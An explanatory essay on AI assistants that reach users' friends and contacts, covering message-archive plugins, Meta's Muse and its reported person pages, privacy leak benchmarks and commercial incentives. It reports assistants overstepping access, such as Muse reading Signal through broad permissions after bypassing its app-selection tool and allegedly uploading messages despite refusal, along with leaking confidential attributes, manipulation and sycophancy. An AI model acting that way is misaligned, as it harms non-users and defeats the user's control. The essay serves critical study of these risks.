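# AI assistants that watch and influence a user's friends, family and contacts

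## What are these assistants, and what is the worry?

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model, takes instructions in ordinary language and carries out tasks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines it by its function, which is to plan and execute sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. The user is the person who sets the assistant up and gives it instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Muse are current examples.

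Most research on assistants is about the user and the machine, but an assistant that helps with someone's life will eventually deal with their friends, relatives and colleagues too. A contact is anyone the user communicates with, whether or not that person has an assistant. A non-user is someone whose words or details reach an assistant they do not operate. The same person can be the user of one assistant and a non-user of another, and this is becoming the norm as assistants spread.

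In an invented example, four friends, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, share a group chat and see each other most weeks. Ana has connected an assistant to her messages, email and calendar. Ben and Chloe have accounts with the same company. Dev uses no assistant and doesn't want one.

### From chatbot to presence

The chatbots of 2022 had very little involvement with users' friends. Ana could describe a quarrel with Ben and ask for advice, but nothing she said carried over to the next conversation. Four additions have since increased that involvement.

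Memory is information that an assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. Usually, the software saves notes or old exchanges, searches them when a new request arrives, and adds whatever looks relevant to the text the model works from. Much of what a person tells an assistant is about other people, so much of what it keeps is too. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an assistant that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations.

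Ana used to have to paste Ben's messages into the chat herself. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI announced a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search, summarize and answer conversations in Apple's Messages app. It can also go through the archive and summarize whom the user talks to and about what, which The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* rightly treats as more revealing than writing a text. This requires approval from the person who installs the plugin but, as Sataua (2026) noted, not from anyone else in those conversations.

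Assistants now also send proactive messages, which are messages that nobody asked for. The software keeps running after the user closes the app, checks the connected accounts, and writes when something has changed or it has a suggestion. Ana then no longer decides when Ben comes up, because her assistant might mention one morning that she hasn't answered him for nine days.

Finally, the assistant can act. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), one prompt that OpenAI suggests for its plugin has ChatGPT check the calendar and reply to a named person with free evenings for dinner. By default, ChatGPT needs the user's approval to send a message, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that users can let it send messages automatically. If Ana chooses that, Dev may get a friendly text from her number that she has never read.

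### Three arrangements

Assistants with these abilities are still designed for one user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when other people are involved. They note that the standard chat format has a single "user" role for all human input, and that training tunes the model's answers to that one person. They group the ways other people get involved into five pathways. For a circle of friends, three arrangements matter most, and people often confuse them.

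In the simplest arrangement, one user's assistant reads about her contacts. Ana's assistant, for example, processes what Ben, Chloe and Dev have written to her, but only Ana has agreed to this. The other three are non-users of that assistant, even though Ben has his own account with the same company. Researchers have given this arrangement little attention. Chen and colleagues coded 123 roles that other people played in the reported risks, and only eight of those roles involved a person simply through information in somebody else's accounts.

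In another arrangement, one company provides separate assistants to many people who know each other. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have their own assistant, which sees one person's side of the friendships. Together, the company's machines handle nearly everything the group writes, but the assistants can pool their information only if someone builds a channel between them, such as a common memory or a way for one assistant to query another, or leaves one open by mistake. Meta, for instance, says each Muse agent runs on its own machine in the cloud, "contained so no one else's agent can reach it".

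Chen and colleagues describe an application that developers had written for one user on one computer. When it ran on a shared cloud server, two people in separate sessions used the same cache (a temporary store of recent data), which did not distinguish between them. Only three of the 58 studies deal with this kind of shared system, so it is hard to say how common such leaks are.

Even if assistants can't share information with each other, the company that runs them may be able to pool it. Meta promised, for later in 2026, a version of Muse encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which suggests that the version it launched in September does not rule out such access. Three assistants can also push a group in one direction without communicating. If Ana and Ben each ask about their quarrel, they consult copies of the same model, so any lean it has, such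 as toward confrontation or toward telling people they are in the right, can affect the advice they both get. Evidence about the model is therefore enough to show that assistants lean the same way, while showing that they pool information requires evidence of a channel.

The remaining arrangement is a shared assistant, which several people address, for example in a group chat. Suppose the friends add one to their chat to plan a holiday. Everyone can see it and instruct it, and Dev becomes a user of sorts when he asks it about trains. A principal is a person whose goals and instructions an assistant is supposed to serve. This assistant has four principals, who may want different holidays, so it is unclear whom it works for.

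Real products mix these. For example, Ana's personal assistant might message Ben's to agree on a date. Chen and colleagues count this as a separate pathway.

### Four conditions

There are several worries about these assistants, and each depends on different conditions. Four conditions cover most of the worries: the assistant can see widely, observes continuously, can influence people, and has an objective other than their welfare.

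Wide sight means that an assistant, or the company behind it, can see the words and details of many people. The risk is that it exposes someone's private information. Gabriel and colleagues imagine two assistants negotiating where their users will have dinner. One explains that the restaurant must be within walking distance of a sexual health clinic, because its user's partner has an appointment there just beforehand. Nobody intends any harm. The assistant reveals the appointment because it knows about it and the appointment is relevant to the dinner plans.

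The older idea of privacy, which Gabriel and colleagues compare to closed curtains or a locked filing cabinet, divides information into private and public and gives each person control over the private part. This works badly for friendship, because friends tell each other private things all the time. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity instead, the view that privacy is intact when information is passed on in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was first shared. An employee's medical history can go to a medical team, even a team of strangers, without a breach of privacy. If the same history reaches the employee's co-workers, privacy is breached, even though they may know the employee better. Whether there is a breach depends on who passes the information on, who receives it, whom it concerns, and what people in those roles expect of each other.

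Contextual integrity has a large advantage for contacts because it protects non-users as well as users. Under a consent rule, it matters only whether Ana clicked "allow", while contextual integrity requires that the norms Dev was writing under when he messaged Ana permit a company's software to read, keep and reuse the message. There may be no settled answer yet about whether they do. Gabriel and colleagues concede that people disagree about which norms hold, and norms about assistants have had only a few years to form.

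An assistant that watches continuously can learn from a year of messages what a single one would rarely reveal, such as that Chloe writes at three in the morning when she is low, or that Ben and Dev have been drifting apart since the spring. One possible harm is that the system uses its record of when people are vulnerable to influence them at those moments. Another is that people start to write differently when they expect an onlooker. Chen and colleagues report that people who shared an assistant account left out sensitive details, edited their prompts and deleted histories because they thought the others might look. Those onlookers were human, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to friends whose messages a machine reads.

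An assistant can influence Ana because it gives her advice about Ben, drafts her replies to him, and picks which of her friends to bring up. Ordinary persuasion, where the assistant gives reasons and Ana weighs them, is mostly harmless. Manipulation is influence that exploits weaknesses or hides its purpose instead of giving reasons. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a fitness assistant, trained to maximize engagement, that plays on users' worries about their bodies to keep them exercising until they injure themselves. They add that a badly specified training goal can cause this without anyone intending it. Two related but milder problems are sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and dependence, reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces their own abilities or ties. A spillover is an effect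 on people who had no exposure to the assistant themselves but know someone who did. For example, if Ana's assistant keeps assuring her that Ben was in the wrong, that affects Ben and perhaps Dev.

These abilities become harmful when an assistant has an objective other than people's welfare. Companies can measure engagement (how much and how often people use a product) and satisfaction (how well users rate it) far more easily than they can measure whether someone's friendships are going well. If a company tunes an assistant to either measure, the assistant will drift toward whatever raises it, and a company that earns money from attention has less reason to correct the drift. Even without a profit motive, an assistant that serves Ana's goals perfectly has an objective other than Ben's welfare.

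None of the four conditions is new by itself. Email providers have had wide sight and continuous observation for decades, but they did not advise anyone on what to write. A gossip has sight and influence, but usually over a few dozen people, and cannot watch them continuously. Social media feeds come closest to having all four, but a feed does not text Dev in Ana's name. Separating the conditions also makes it easier to see what a given remedy can do. For example, encryption that locks out the maker limits what the maker sees but does not change the assistant's influence over Ana.

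### The hopeful case and an early warning

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published by Meta on 10 August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg makes a serious case that assistants will be good for people's relationships. He expects everyone to have an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf to improve your relationships", along with health, career, finances and much else. He expects the agent to free up time for other people by taking over chores, and to help with what they do together. He writes that his own agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake each weekend, orders the ingredients, and makes suggestions while they bake. He lists a "deepening of relationships" among the results he foresees.

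The essay also addresses two of the four conditions. Zuckerberg responds to the problem of wide sight by promising a fully private mode in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see a person's information. He responds to the problem of a bad objective by defining alignment as making sure that agents share each person's goals and values, "not our company's". He also promises free versions for billions of people and an auction in which those who want more computing power pay for it. PPC Land, a site that covers the advertising business, searched the essay and found that it never mentions advertising.

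The baking story is weak evidence, since it concerns one family and comes from the man selling the product. The mechanism is still plausible. Plenty of friendships lapse because nobody arranged anything, and an assistant that arranges things could help. Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, also see promise, and suggest that assistants could mediate between people and find common ground they had missed. Their study is nonetheless the best early statement of the concerns. It dates from 2024, when few products could do what they describe, and it consists of argument and foresight, with no measurements of its own.

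An assistant that its makers tune for engagement and that adapts to its user offers company without friction. Gabriel and colleagues also fear that people who get used to this will expect the same of each other, or will withdraw from each other altogether. They quote a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who liked the fact that "I don't have to deal with his family, kids, or his friends". Critics of Zuckerberg's essay have since made similar points. A reply in Tech Policy Press argued that relationships need negotiation, compromise and care, and that an agent devoted to my goals "makes no comparable claim on me". Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's attachments to computers for decades, told Fortune (2026) that the plan would "delegate things that other people savor". Baking with a daughter seems a fair example, though Zuckerberg would presumably reply that he still does the baking himself.

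The other part concerns what happens when everybody has a loyal assistant. Zuckerberg compares this to a courtroom, where it would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but justice would improve if everyone had one. Gabriel and colleagues consider a smaller dispute, in which Rita wants Japanese food, Robert wants Italian, and their assistants have to book a table. Whichever assistant commits fastest and most firmly gets its user's choice. If Rita's assistant wins, Robert finds his options closed off, and over time he may trust her less, without either of them realizing that the software is to blame. Courts have judges and rules of procedure to restrain advocates, but friends mostly rely on each other not to press an advantage. It is unclear whether anyone will build assistants that show the same restraint.

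The two sides also disagree about what would count as success. Zuckerberg reasons that people won't adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive matters, so if billions of people use and scrutinize them, the problem of aligning agents with individuals' interests "will have" been solved. Gabriel and colleagues had already described how this could fail: people tend to adopt and like technologies that meet their short-term wants, regardless of the long-term effects on them. Adoption also reflects only the choices of users such as Ana, Ben and Chloe, and not those of their friend Dev, whose messages are in all three accounts.

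## What can an assistant learn about people who never agreed to it?

Dev has never opened an account with an AI company, so any information an assistant has about him came through someone else. Chen and colleagues sorted the ways this happens into five pathways. The first three in the table cover people who interact with an assistant or share its systems, and the last two cover people who do neither.

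| Pathway | Example | Studies (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Several people use one assistant | Members of a household control the heating through the same assistant, though they like different temperatures | 32 |
| One user's assistant deals with other people, or with their assistants | An assistant at work contacts colleagues to collect information that each of them holds | 18 |
| Separate users depend on the same hidden machinery | Two departments share a document search system, and one department's files turn up in the other's answers | 3 |
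| A user's accounts contain information about other people | A mailbox holds years of letters from friends who don't use the assistant | 6 |
| A device picks up people nearby | A note-taking assistant captures everyone who speaks in a meeting | 9 |

Some studies count toward several pathways, so the last column adds up to more than 58. Only 14 of the studies deal with people who take no part at all.

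Dev's control over what he reveals also varies. If the friends add a shared assistant to their chat, he can see it there and choose his words. If Chloe records a dinner, he may notice the device. But when Ana connects her message archive to an assistant, nothing changes on Dev's phone, and the assistant gets messages he wrote years before he had any reason to be careful.

### ChatGPT and the message archive

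OpenAI's Messages plugin, released in August 2026, opens this kind of archive. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists three of the permissions the plugin needs on a Mac. AppleScript lets one program give commands to another. Accessibility, which Apple designed for people with disabilities, lets a program read and operate the windows of other apps. Full Disk Access lets a program open most files on the computer, including the one where Apple stores old messages. The plugin handles SMS and RCS, the newer standard replacing it, as well as Apple's iMessage, so the archive includes friends with Android phones too.

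OpenAI says that the plugin runs locally on the user's Mac by default, and that installing it does not make ChatGPT start reading or indexing past messages. ChatGPT opens the archive only when the user asks for something that requires it, and nothing uploads the whole history automatically. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, OpenAI also told TechCrunch that message content stays on the user's computer and that OpenAI does not save it on its servers, though users can choose to save conversation data to the cloud.

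These limits make the plugin quite different from a program that copies everything on the first day, but they are mostly about storage. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, so the passages a model summarizes presumably have to be sent there, even if the company keeps no copy. The limits also depend on what Ana requests. If she asks for a summary of everything Dev has written about his job since 2021, that is the kind of specific request OpenAI describes, and Dev has no say in it.

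Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, called the plugin "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. He accepts that it leaves Apple's encryption intact. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so that nobody in between can read it. Walsh objects that a third party can now also read the message once it is unscrambled on the recipient's Mac. The people who write to that Mac get no notice of this.

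Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, found the word spyware "a little too strong". He told Sataua that spyware takes information without permission, whereas this feature is off until the user turns it on. He still saw "significant risk" in it, and said that people who give OpenAI or Anthropic access to their messages lose many of the benefits of encryption. Richardson and Walsh disagree less than they seem to, because Richardson is talking about the user's permission and Walsh about everybody else's. Spyware is the wrong word for what Ana installs on her own computer, but the comparison is fairer for Dev, because software he doesn't know about can read what he wrote in confidence.

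An assistant that searches Ana's whole message archive can read Dev's messages without her deciding to share any of them. Friends could always betray a confidence without such a tool, and Ana could show Dev's message to her sister or paste a screenshot of it into a chatbot. Walsh argues that the plugin is different because it lets an outsider into the conversation, whereas a screenshot is one person's breach of trust. The difference in effort seems to be a stronger argument. To share a screenshot, Ana must pick out a message and decide to pass it on, and that decision protects Dev fairly well. With the archive search, she can ask about holiday dates and the software may have to go through his messages about his divorce to find the answer.

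### Muse and its page for every person

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a "secure, private personal AI agent" that offers help and ideas without being asked. *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the American advocacy group EPIC (Electronic Privacy Information Center), notes that Meta's suggested uses included filling out forms, negotiating for the user and replying to emails. The assistant can do all of these jobs better if it can identify the user's friends and colleagues.

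Muse, Meta's AI agent, has internal instructions that call for a "page for every person in the user's life", with updates reportedly once an hour, according to *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026). Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted the instructions and gave them to Wired. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (Booth, 2026) also reports on internal instructions, and adds that Muse maps people who don't use it and shares anonymized insights across its system.

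So Dev probably has a page, and if Ana, Ben and Chloe all used Muse he would have three. The instructions are good evidence of what Meta wants the software to do, but weaker evidence of what the pages contain, since a model can follow an instruction badly and a page about a distant cousin may hold little more than a name. Even if no other agent can reach a user's Muse, as Meta promises, sharing anonymized insights still passes information between users, though only a little if the anonymization works. That is hard to judge without seeing an insight. "Users like shorter reminders" would harm nobody, but a detailed story about a breakup in a small town could identify people without naming them.

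A breach of the system that stores a friend's page could also expose it. Wilkins, citing 404 Media, writes that shortly before launch Meta's engineers found a flaw that would have let users break into the database behind the agent, and fixed it in a "mad dash". An unnamed insider told 404 Media that many senior engineers think a massive breach is inevitable. It is unclear whether the pages about friends and family were in that database.

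### How Muse read Signal

In November, Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister. The sister had written on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that people choose largely for its privacy, and the employee had not connected Signal to Muse. She described this in one of more than two dozen internal posts that Paul (2026) reviewed for the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

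Paul then tried to reproduce the access with staff from Signal and from the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. A tool called Connector lets users choose the apps they want Muse to work with. When the testers asked for Signal messages, Muse bypassed Connector and used broader permissions from its initial setup.

On an Android phone, the assistant read the notifications. A messaging app's notification normally shows the sender and some of the text, and any app with notification access can read both. The assistant should therefore be able to read new messages as they arrive, but not old conversations, and it should learn little if the recipient has set Signal to hide message text in notifications. That setting is on the recipient's phone, so the sister could not have changed it for her.

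On a Mac, Muse combined the accessibility permission with screenshots, so it could operate Signal and capture what appeared. This could expose much more than the notification route, because a program that can scroll through an app can reach anything the app displays. With both methods, Muse read the text after the recipient's device had decrypted it, so it did not need to break Signal's encryption. Walsh had pointed out this weakness in August.

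Constantin (2026) also reports, in *'An extreme privacy violation'*, that the same requests failed on an iPhone. They probably failed because Apple isolates iPhone apps from each other more strictly. An iPhone app normally can't read another app's notifications or take over the screen to operate another app, so neither route would be available. Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026) cautions that the result holds for the setup the testers used and may not hold for later devices or versions.

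Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports how Meta says those permissions work. Android users must opt in to notification access, which any app can request. Mac users who click "allow" for accessibility and screen recording must confirm the choice again on a settings screen. Meta also said that its employees have versions of Muse that the public does not.

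This last point might explain why one employee found the permission on by default even though Meta says users must opt in. It doesn't explain the outside tests, which led Paul to conclude that the access was continuing and could affect other people. The dispute is partly about what counts as explicit permission. Someone who allows screen recording so that Muse can fill out a form has given a permission that technically covers Signal too, but they may not have meant to include Signal, and the employee who complained plainly had not.

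AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) had reported in September that Muse also took past and present conversations from Apple's Messages and uploaded them to Meta's cloud, even when the user told it not to. A columnist for Inc. magazine made a similar accusation about private chats on a Mac. These claims are more serious than the Signal findings because Muse allegedly ignored a refusal, but they are less well supported, since outside experts helped run the Signal test. In November, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over what agents can use.

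### Other people's messages, or invented ones?

Several Meta employees received messages from Muse that seemed meant for somebody else. One was chatting with it about fishing weather when it also gave him the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances were another person's. Muse told others about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed. One worried about a "possible cross-account context leak" after Muse mentioned picking up a coffee table.

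These could be real details from another account, or Muse could have made them up. Language models produce false statements that look like facts, which researchers call hallucinations, and a model can generate an exact balance such as $2,722.58 as easily as a vague one. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave his colleagues a plausible explanation. He wrote that built-in prompts push Muse to engage people between sessions, and that it appeared to be inventing messages in response. He said the inventions unfortunately lean toward "the most uncomfortable topics".

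Roberts said that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. Ma makes the stronger claim that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but doesn't say who confirmed it. Paul could not establish which explanation was right. Meta could presumably settle some cases by checking whether the text appears in any other user's data, and it would help if someone outside the company could see the results. Until then, hallucination seems to me the more likely explanation because Meta's own engineer offered a specific mechanism, but Roberts applied it only to "many" of the cases, so there may be exceptions.

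If the assistant made up the bank balances, it may not have exposed a real person's account. Contacts still have reason to worry, because an assistant that makes up bank balances can also make up a message from Ben or a grudge that Chloe never held. Ana would have good reason to believe it, since the assistant does read her messages. Real and invented information can be hard to tell apart. The Signal reminder looked just as strange as the bank balances when it arrived, but the assistant turned out to have real access behind it.

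A separate incident in October did expose real documents. Muse users could share a conversation through a link, and the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 of these addresses in public records of internet lookups. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that Muse gave each shared page a random code too long to guess, but put it in the part of the web address that computers look up to find a site. Some services keep and sell records of these lookups. Anyone who searched the records could rebuild the link and open the page, usually without logging in.

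Claroc looked at a few hundred pages and found most unremarkable. The exceptions included a small-business owner's loan application, a calendar of employees' holidays, and notes for a confidential recruitment call that named a contact inside an AI lab. The employees and the contact had no part in sharing those pages. The 6,800 figure is the number of addresses, not of sensitive conversations, and Claroc found no sign that anyone had misused them. Meta paused the sharing feature while it reviewed the report.

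### Signal's objections

Even when Signal encrypts a message, an assistant on the recipient's phone may be able to read it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation that runs Signal, was warning about this a year before the Muse story, as Nolan (2025) reported in *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a June 2026 interview in which she objected to agents that need access to messages, calendars and credit cards, and called them a backdoor to private data.

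On 20 November 2026, Signal began restricting screenshots on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'*). The change targets assistants that Apple and Google build into their operating systems. Siri AI's Onscreen Awareness feature and Google's Gemini Intelligence both capture what is on the screen so that the assistant can answer questions about it. Signal took a similar step in 2025 against Recall, a Microsoft feature that stored pictures of users' screens.

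Apple's restrictions apparently kept Muse out of Signal on iPhones, but Apple's own assistant is part of the system that enforces them. A company that controls the operating system can block its rivals' assistants and let its own in. That may protect users from careless outsiders, but the company's own assistant could still read Dev's messages.

Whittaker calls the block "incomplete" because it can't stop an agent from reading message content already in the device's files. She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give app developers a simple way to opt out of AI access and to document accurately what the agents do. Users can also switch the block off. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) quotes Signal's warning that this may expose "your (and your contacts') Signal content". I think the mention of contacts is the important part, because Dev may have chosen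 Signal to keep his messages private, yet the setting that protects him is on Ana's phone.

People do find it useful to ask assistants about what is on their screens, and somebody with poor eyesight may want a message read aloud. Apple's accessibility tools exist for such people, but Muse also uses them on the Mac. A rule that blocked every program able to read the screen would block screen readers too, so an operating system has to distinguish between programs that have much the same technical abilities but different purposes.

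### Group chats and listening devices

ChatGPT's Messages plugin can summarize a group chat, so one member can decide to let the assistant read what everyone in the chat has written. When OpenAI introduced its own group chats in November 2025, in which several people talk with ChatGPT together, it kept users' personal memory out of them and said the conversations would create no new memories. That is a sensible boundary, since one study in the review by Chen and colleagues found that models leaked more private information in conversations with several people than in comparable one-to-one conversations. A leak in a group also reaches every member at once.

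Groups also make it harder for an assistant to get its facts right. The review includes cases in which assistants attributed a statement to the wrong speaker or merged the beliefs of several people. If Ben mentions that he is looking for a new job and the assistant files it under Dev, Dev can't correct the false record because he doesn't know it exists.

Assistants in glasses, pendants and other listening devices can learn about people from what they say aloud, even if they never write anything. Chen and colleagues describe wearable assistants that process the speech of relatives and bystanders, and voice systems that mistake a similar-sounding person nearby for the user. Such devices often wait for a wake phrase, which signals to people in the room that the device is listening. In October 2026, TechSpot reported that Meta had admitted its smart glasses had been recording conversations without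 a wake phrase.

### How many chats does this reach?

If few people use these assistants, most conversations remain inaccessible to them. But the share of conversations they can access grows much faster than the share of people who use them.

Suppose that a share p of people give an assistant access to their messages, and that Dev is in a chat with k other people. Each of them has a probability of 1 − p of not giving access. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance that at least one of them exposes the chat is

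1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one person in five uses such an assistant (p = 0.2), the chance that at least one assistant can read a chat with five others (k = 5) is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. That chance passes one half when p reaches about 13%. In a chat with twenty others, it is 64% at p = 5%.

Muse had 10 million downloads by November. If each were a different American who had connected their messages, p would be around 3%, and a chat with five others would be exposed 14% of the time. This rough estimate is too high for Muse alone, because many downloads are abroad and only about a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day. But it leaves out ChatGPT and every other assistant. The assistants in iOS and Android could change p the most, since nobody has to download them, and p would then depend largely on what Apple and Google turn on by default.

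Friends recommend apps to each other, work at the same companies and have similar views about privacy, so adoption clusters. Suppose p still averages 20%, but is 5% in half of all circles and 35% in the other half. A chat with five others then has a 23% chance of being exposed in the low-adoption circles and an 88% chance in the high-adoption ones. The average is 56%, compared with 67% if everyone chose independently. In the extreme case, where either everybody in a circle uses an assistant or nobody does, the figure falls to 20%. Clustering lowers the share of exposed chats because it puts more assistants in chats that are already exposed.

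Clustering does, however, put more assistants in each exposed chat. If each of five people in a chat has a 20% chance of using an assistant, the chat has one assistant on average, however their choices cluster. An exposed chat averages about 1.5 assistants when the choices are independent, 1.8 in the example with keen and reluctant circles, and five in the extreme case. If those assistants all come from one company, it sees the same friendships through several people. So clustering helps many people who avoid assistants, because their friends tend to avoid assistants too, but makes things worse for someone like Dev, whose friends use them.

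Dev also belongs to more than one social circle. If he has four separate groups of five friends, and in each group there is a 20% chance that everyone adopts an assistant and an 80% chance that nobody does, the chance that at least one group exposes him is 59%. If all twenty friends adopted independently, it would be 99%. Dev avoids exposure only if nobody in any of his circles uses an assistant, which is hard to arrange even when adoption clusters strongly.

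These numbers may be too high because a chat counts as exposed once one member has given an assistant access, even though the assistant may never read it. OpenAI says ChatGPT won't read it until somebody asks. The numbers may also be too low because old messages remain searchable. If Ben installs a plugin in 2029, it can search what Dev wrote in 2026, so for any message Dev sends today, p should include everyone who will give an assistant access while they still have the thread.

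In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a Facebook personality quiz collected data about people who had never agreed to it. Roughly 300,000 people installed the quiz, and Facebook at the time let such apps collect data about a user's friends. Facebook later estimated that data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for each person who installed the quiz, had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. An assistant with access to messages would reach fewer people per user, since most of us write to far fewer people than we befriend on Facebook, but it would learn much more about each of them.

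### From access to knowledge

Access to a message matters more if a machine can work out things that the message doesn't state. A writer might reveal their city, for example, by calling a kind of road junction by a name used only there. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to guess attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. They compared the guesses with labels from people who had studied the same profiles. The best model, GPT-4, matched the human labels about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost.

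This result came from real text, analysed one writer at a time by a model that is now far out of date. Today's models would presumably do at least as well. Reddit users also write for strangers and often take some care to stay anonymous, while Dev writes to people who already know where he lives. His messages are full of names, places and plans, so an assistant that reads them can learn the basics with little inference. It could also infer things he hasn't told anyone, such as that he drinks more when he is out of work.

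An assistant may not need a person's own words to learn about them. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) measured how well the past posts of Twitter users and their contacts could predict what a user would write next, in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*. The contacts' posts alone provided about 95% of the predictive accuracy that was possible in principle, and posts from eight or nine contacts predicted a person's writing about as well as the person's own past posts did. The researchers concluded that somebody could in principle profile a person who had left the platform.

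That result is the closest thing to a direct test of Dev's situation, though it concerns networks rather than single users. But it is an upper limit on how accurately any method could predict words. Friends write about the same football match at the same time, which makes their vocabulary predictable without revealing anybody's secrets. I think the result is good evidence that an assistant could learn a lot about a person from their friends, but poor evidence about which private facts it could extract.

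### Does it keep what it learns to itself?

An assistant that knows a lot about Dev might still do little harm if it were discreet. Chen and colleagues collected 118 cases of risk, 94 of which had empirical support in the studies that reported them. That support includes benchmarks and laboratory experiments as well as observations of people. Some of those cases concern discretion. Assistants that shared information on a user's behalf told outsiders more than the task required. When people shared a voice assistant, one could ask a question and hear something sensitive that another had said earlier. In assistants with a memory for several users, deleting or redacting an item did not always remove it for everyone.

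The clearest numbers come from *CIMemories* (2025), a benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues that applies contextual integrity to memory. The researchers invented users with more than a hundred personal attributes each, about matters such as health and money, and put these in the model's memory. The models then had to carry out tasks for various recipients. An attribute could be essential for one task and inappropriate for another, and revealing it where it did not belong counted as a violation.

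In the worst case, a model revealed 69% of the attributes it should have withheld. Models with fewer violations often avoided them by leaving out information the task required. GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different attributes on different attempts. A model can therefore pass a short test of discretion and still reveal a good deal over months of daily use. Telling the models to respect privacy did not fix this, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

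The users were simulated and the models are no longer the best available, so the percentages probably don't describe current products. The accumulation of leaks is more likely to persist, because an assistant that makes occasional mistakes will make more of them the more it is used. The test was also easier than Dev's case in one respect, because all the secrets belonged to the user, whose interests the assistant was supposed to serve. A user who reads her assistant's drafts has some chance of catching a leak about herself. But if Ana's assistant mentions Dev's debts while arranging a dinner with Chloe, Ana may not realize that he told her about them in confidence, and Dev will find out only if one of them tells him.

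## Why would an assistant be built to please and to hold attention?

A company may earn more from an assistant that flatters Ana by taking her side in a quarrel than from one that tells her she was unfair to Ben. By contrast, no company gains when its assistant reveals Dev's debts. Revenue and training both favor flattery, even if nobody plans it, because companies earn more when people come back, and they train and choose their models partly by whether people liked the answers and came back.

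### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions probably create the weakest pressure. Ana pays the same fee however much she uses the assistant, and each answer uses computing power the company pays for, so in the short run the company earns more from her if she rarely uses it. But people tend to cancel what they don't use, so the company has a reason to keep her coming back, though not to keep her talking for hours. OpenAI said in January 2026 that subscriptions, then $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and $200 for Pro, remained its long-term priority, as Fortune (2026) reported.

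Advertising rewards attention more directly, because every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) began testing ads on US adults who use its free or cheap Go tier. It says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. If OpenAI keeps these promises, a hotel can't pay for a recommendation, but OpenAI still earns more when Ana talks to ChatGPT more often. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that strong commercial incentives could erode the early safeguards. According to Communicate's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*, she compared this to how advertising developed at Facebook.

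Muse has no ads. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month, and that Meta expects the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of people. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. In October, Zuckerberg told analysts that people used Muse mostly for shopping and that the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Meta's existing apps bring in "several hundreds of dollars annually" for each American user, and he expects Muse to bring in more.

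Earning $300 a year from one person through fees would be hard. If Meta took 5% (an invented figure) of a $200 purchase, it would earn $10, so Muse would have to handle 30 of these purchases a year. Some people will also pay for subscriptions, but a free user who only chats costs Meta money and brings in nothing. *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, reports that the computing bill is one reason Zuckerberg wants to start charging "somewhat sooner" than Meta usually does with a new product.

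Commissions therefore give Meta more reason to turn Ana's conversations into purchases than to keep her talking, and friends and family provide plenty of occasions to buy things. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces a promotional picture for Muse with the sample message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" A busy parent may welcome this. But if Muse suggests sending Ben a present after the quarrel, Ana can't know whether it would have suggested a phone call instead if phone calls earned a fee.

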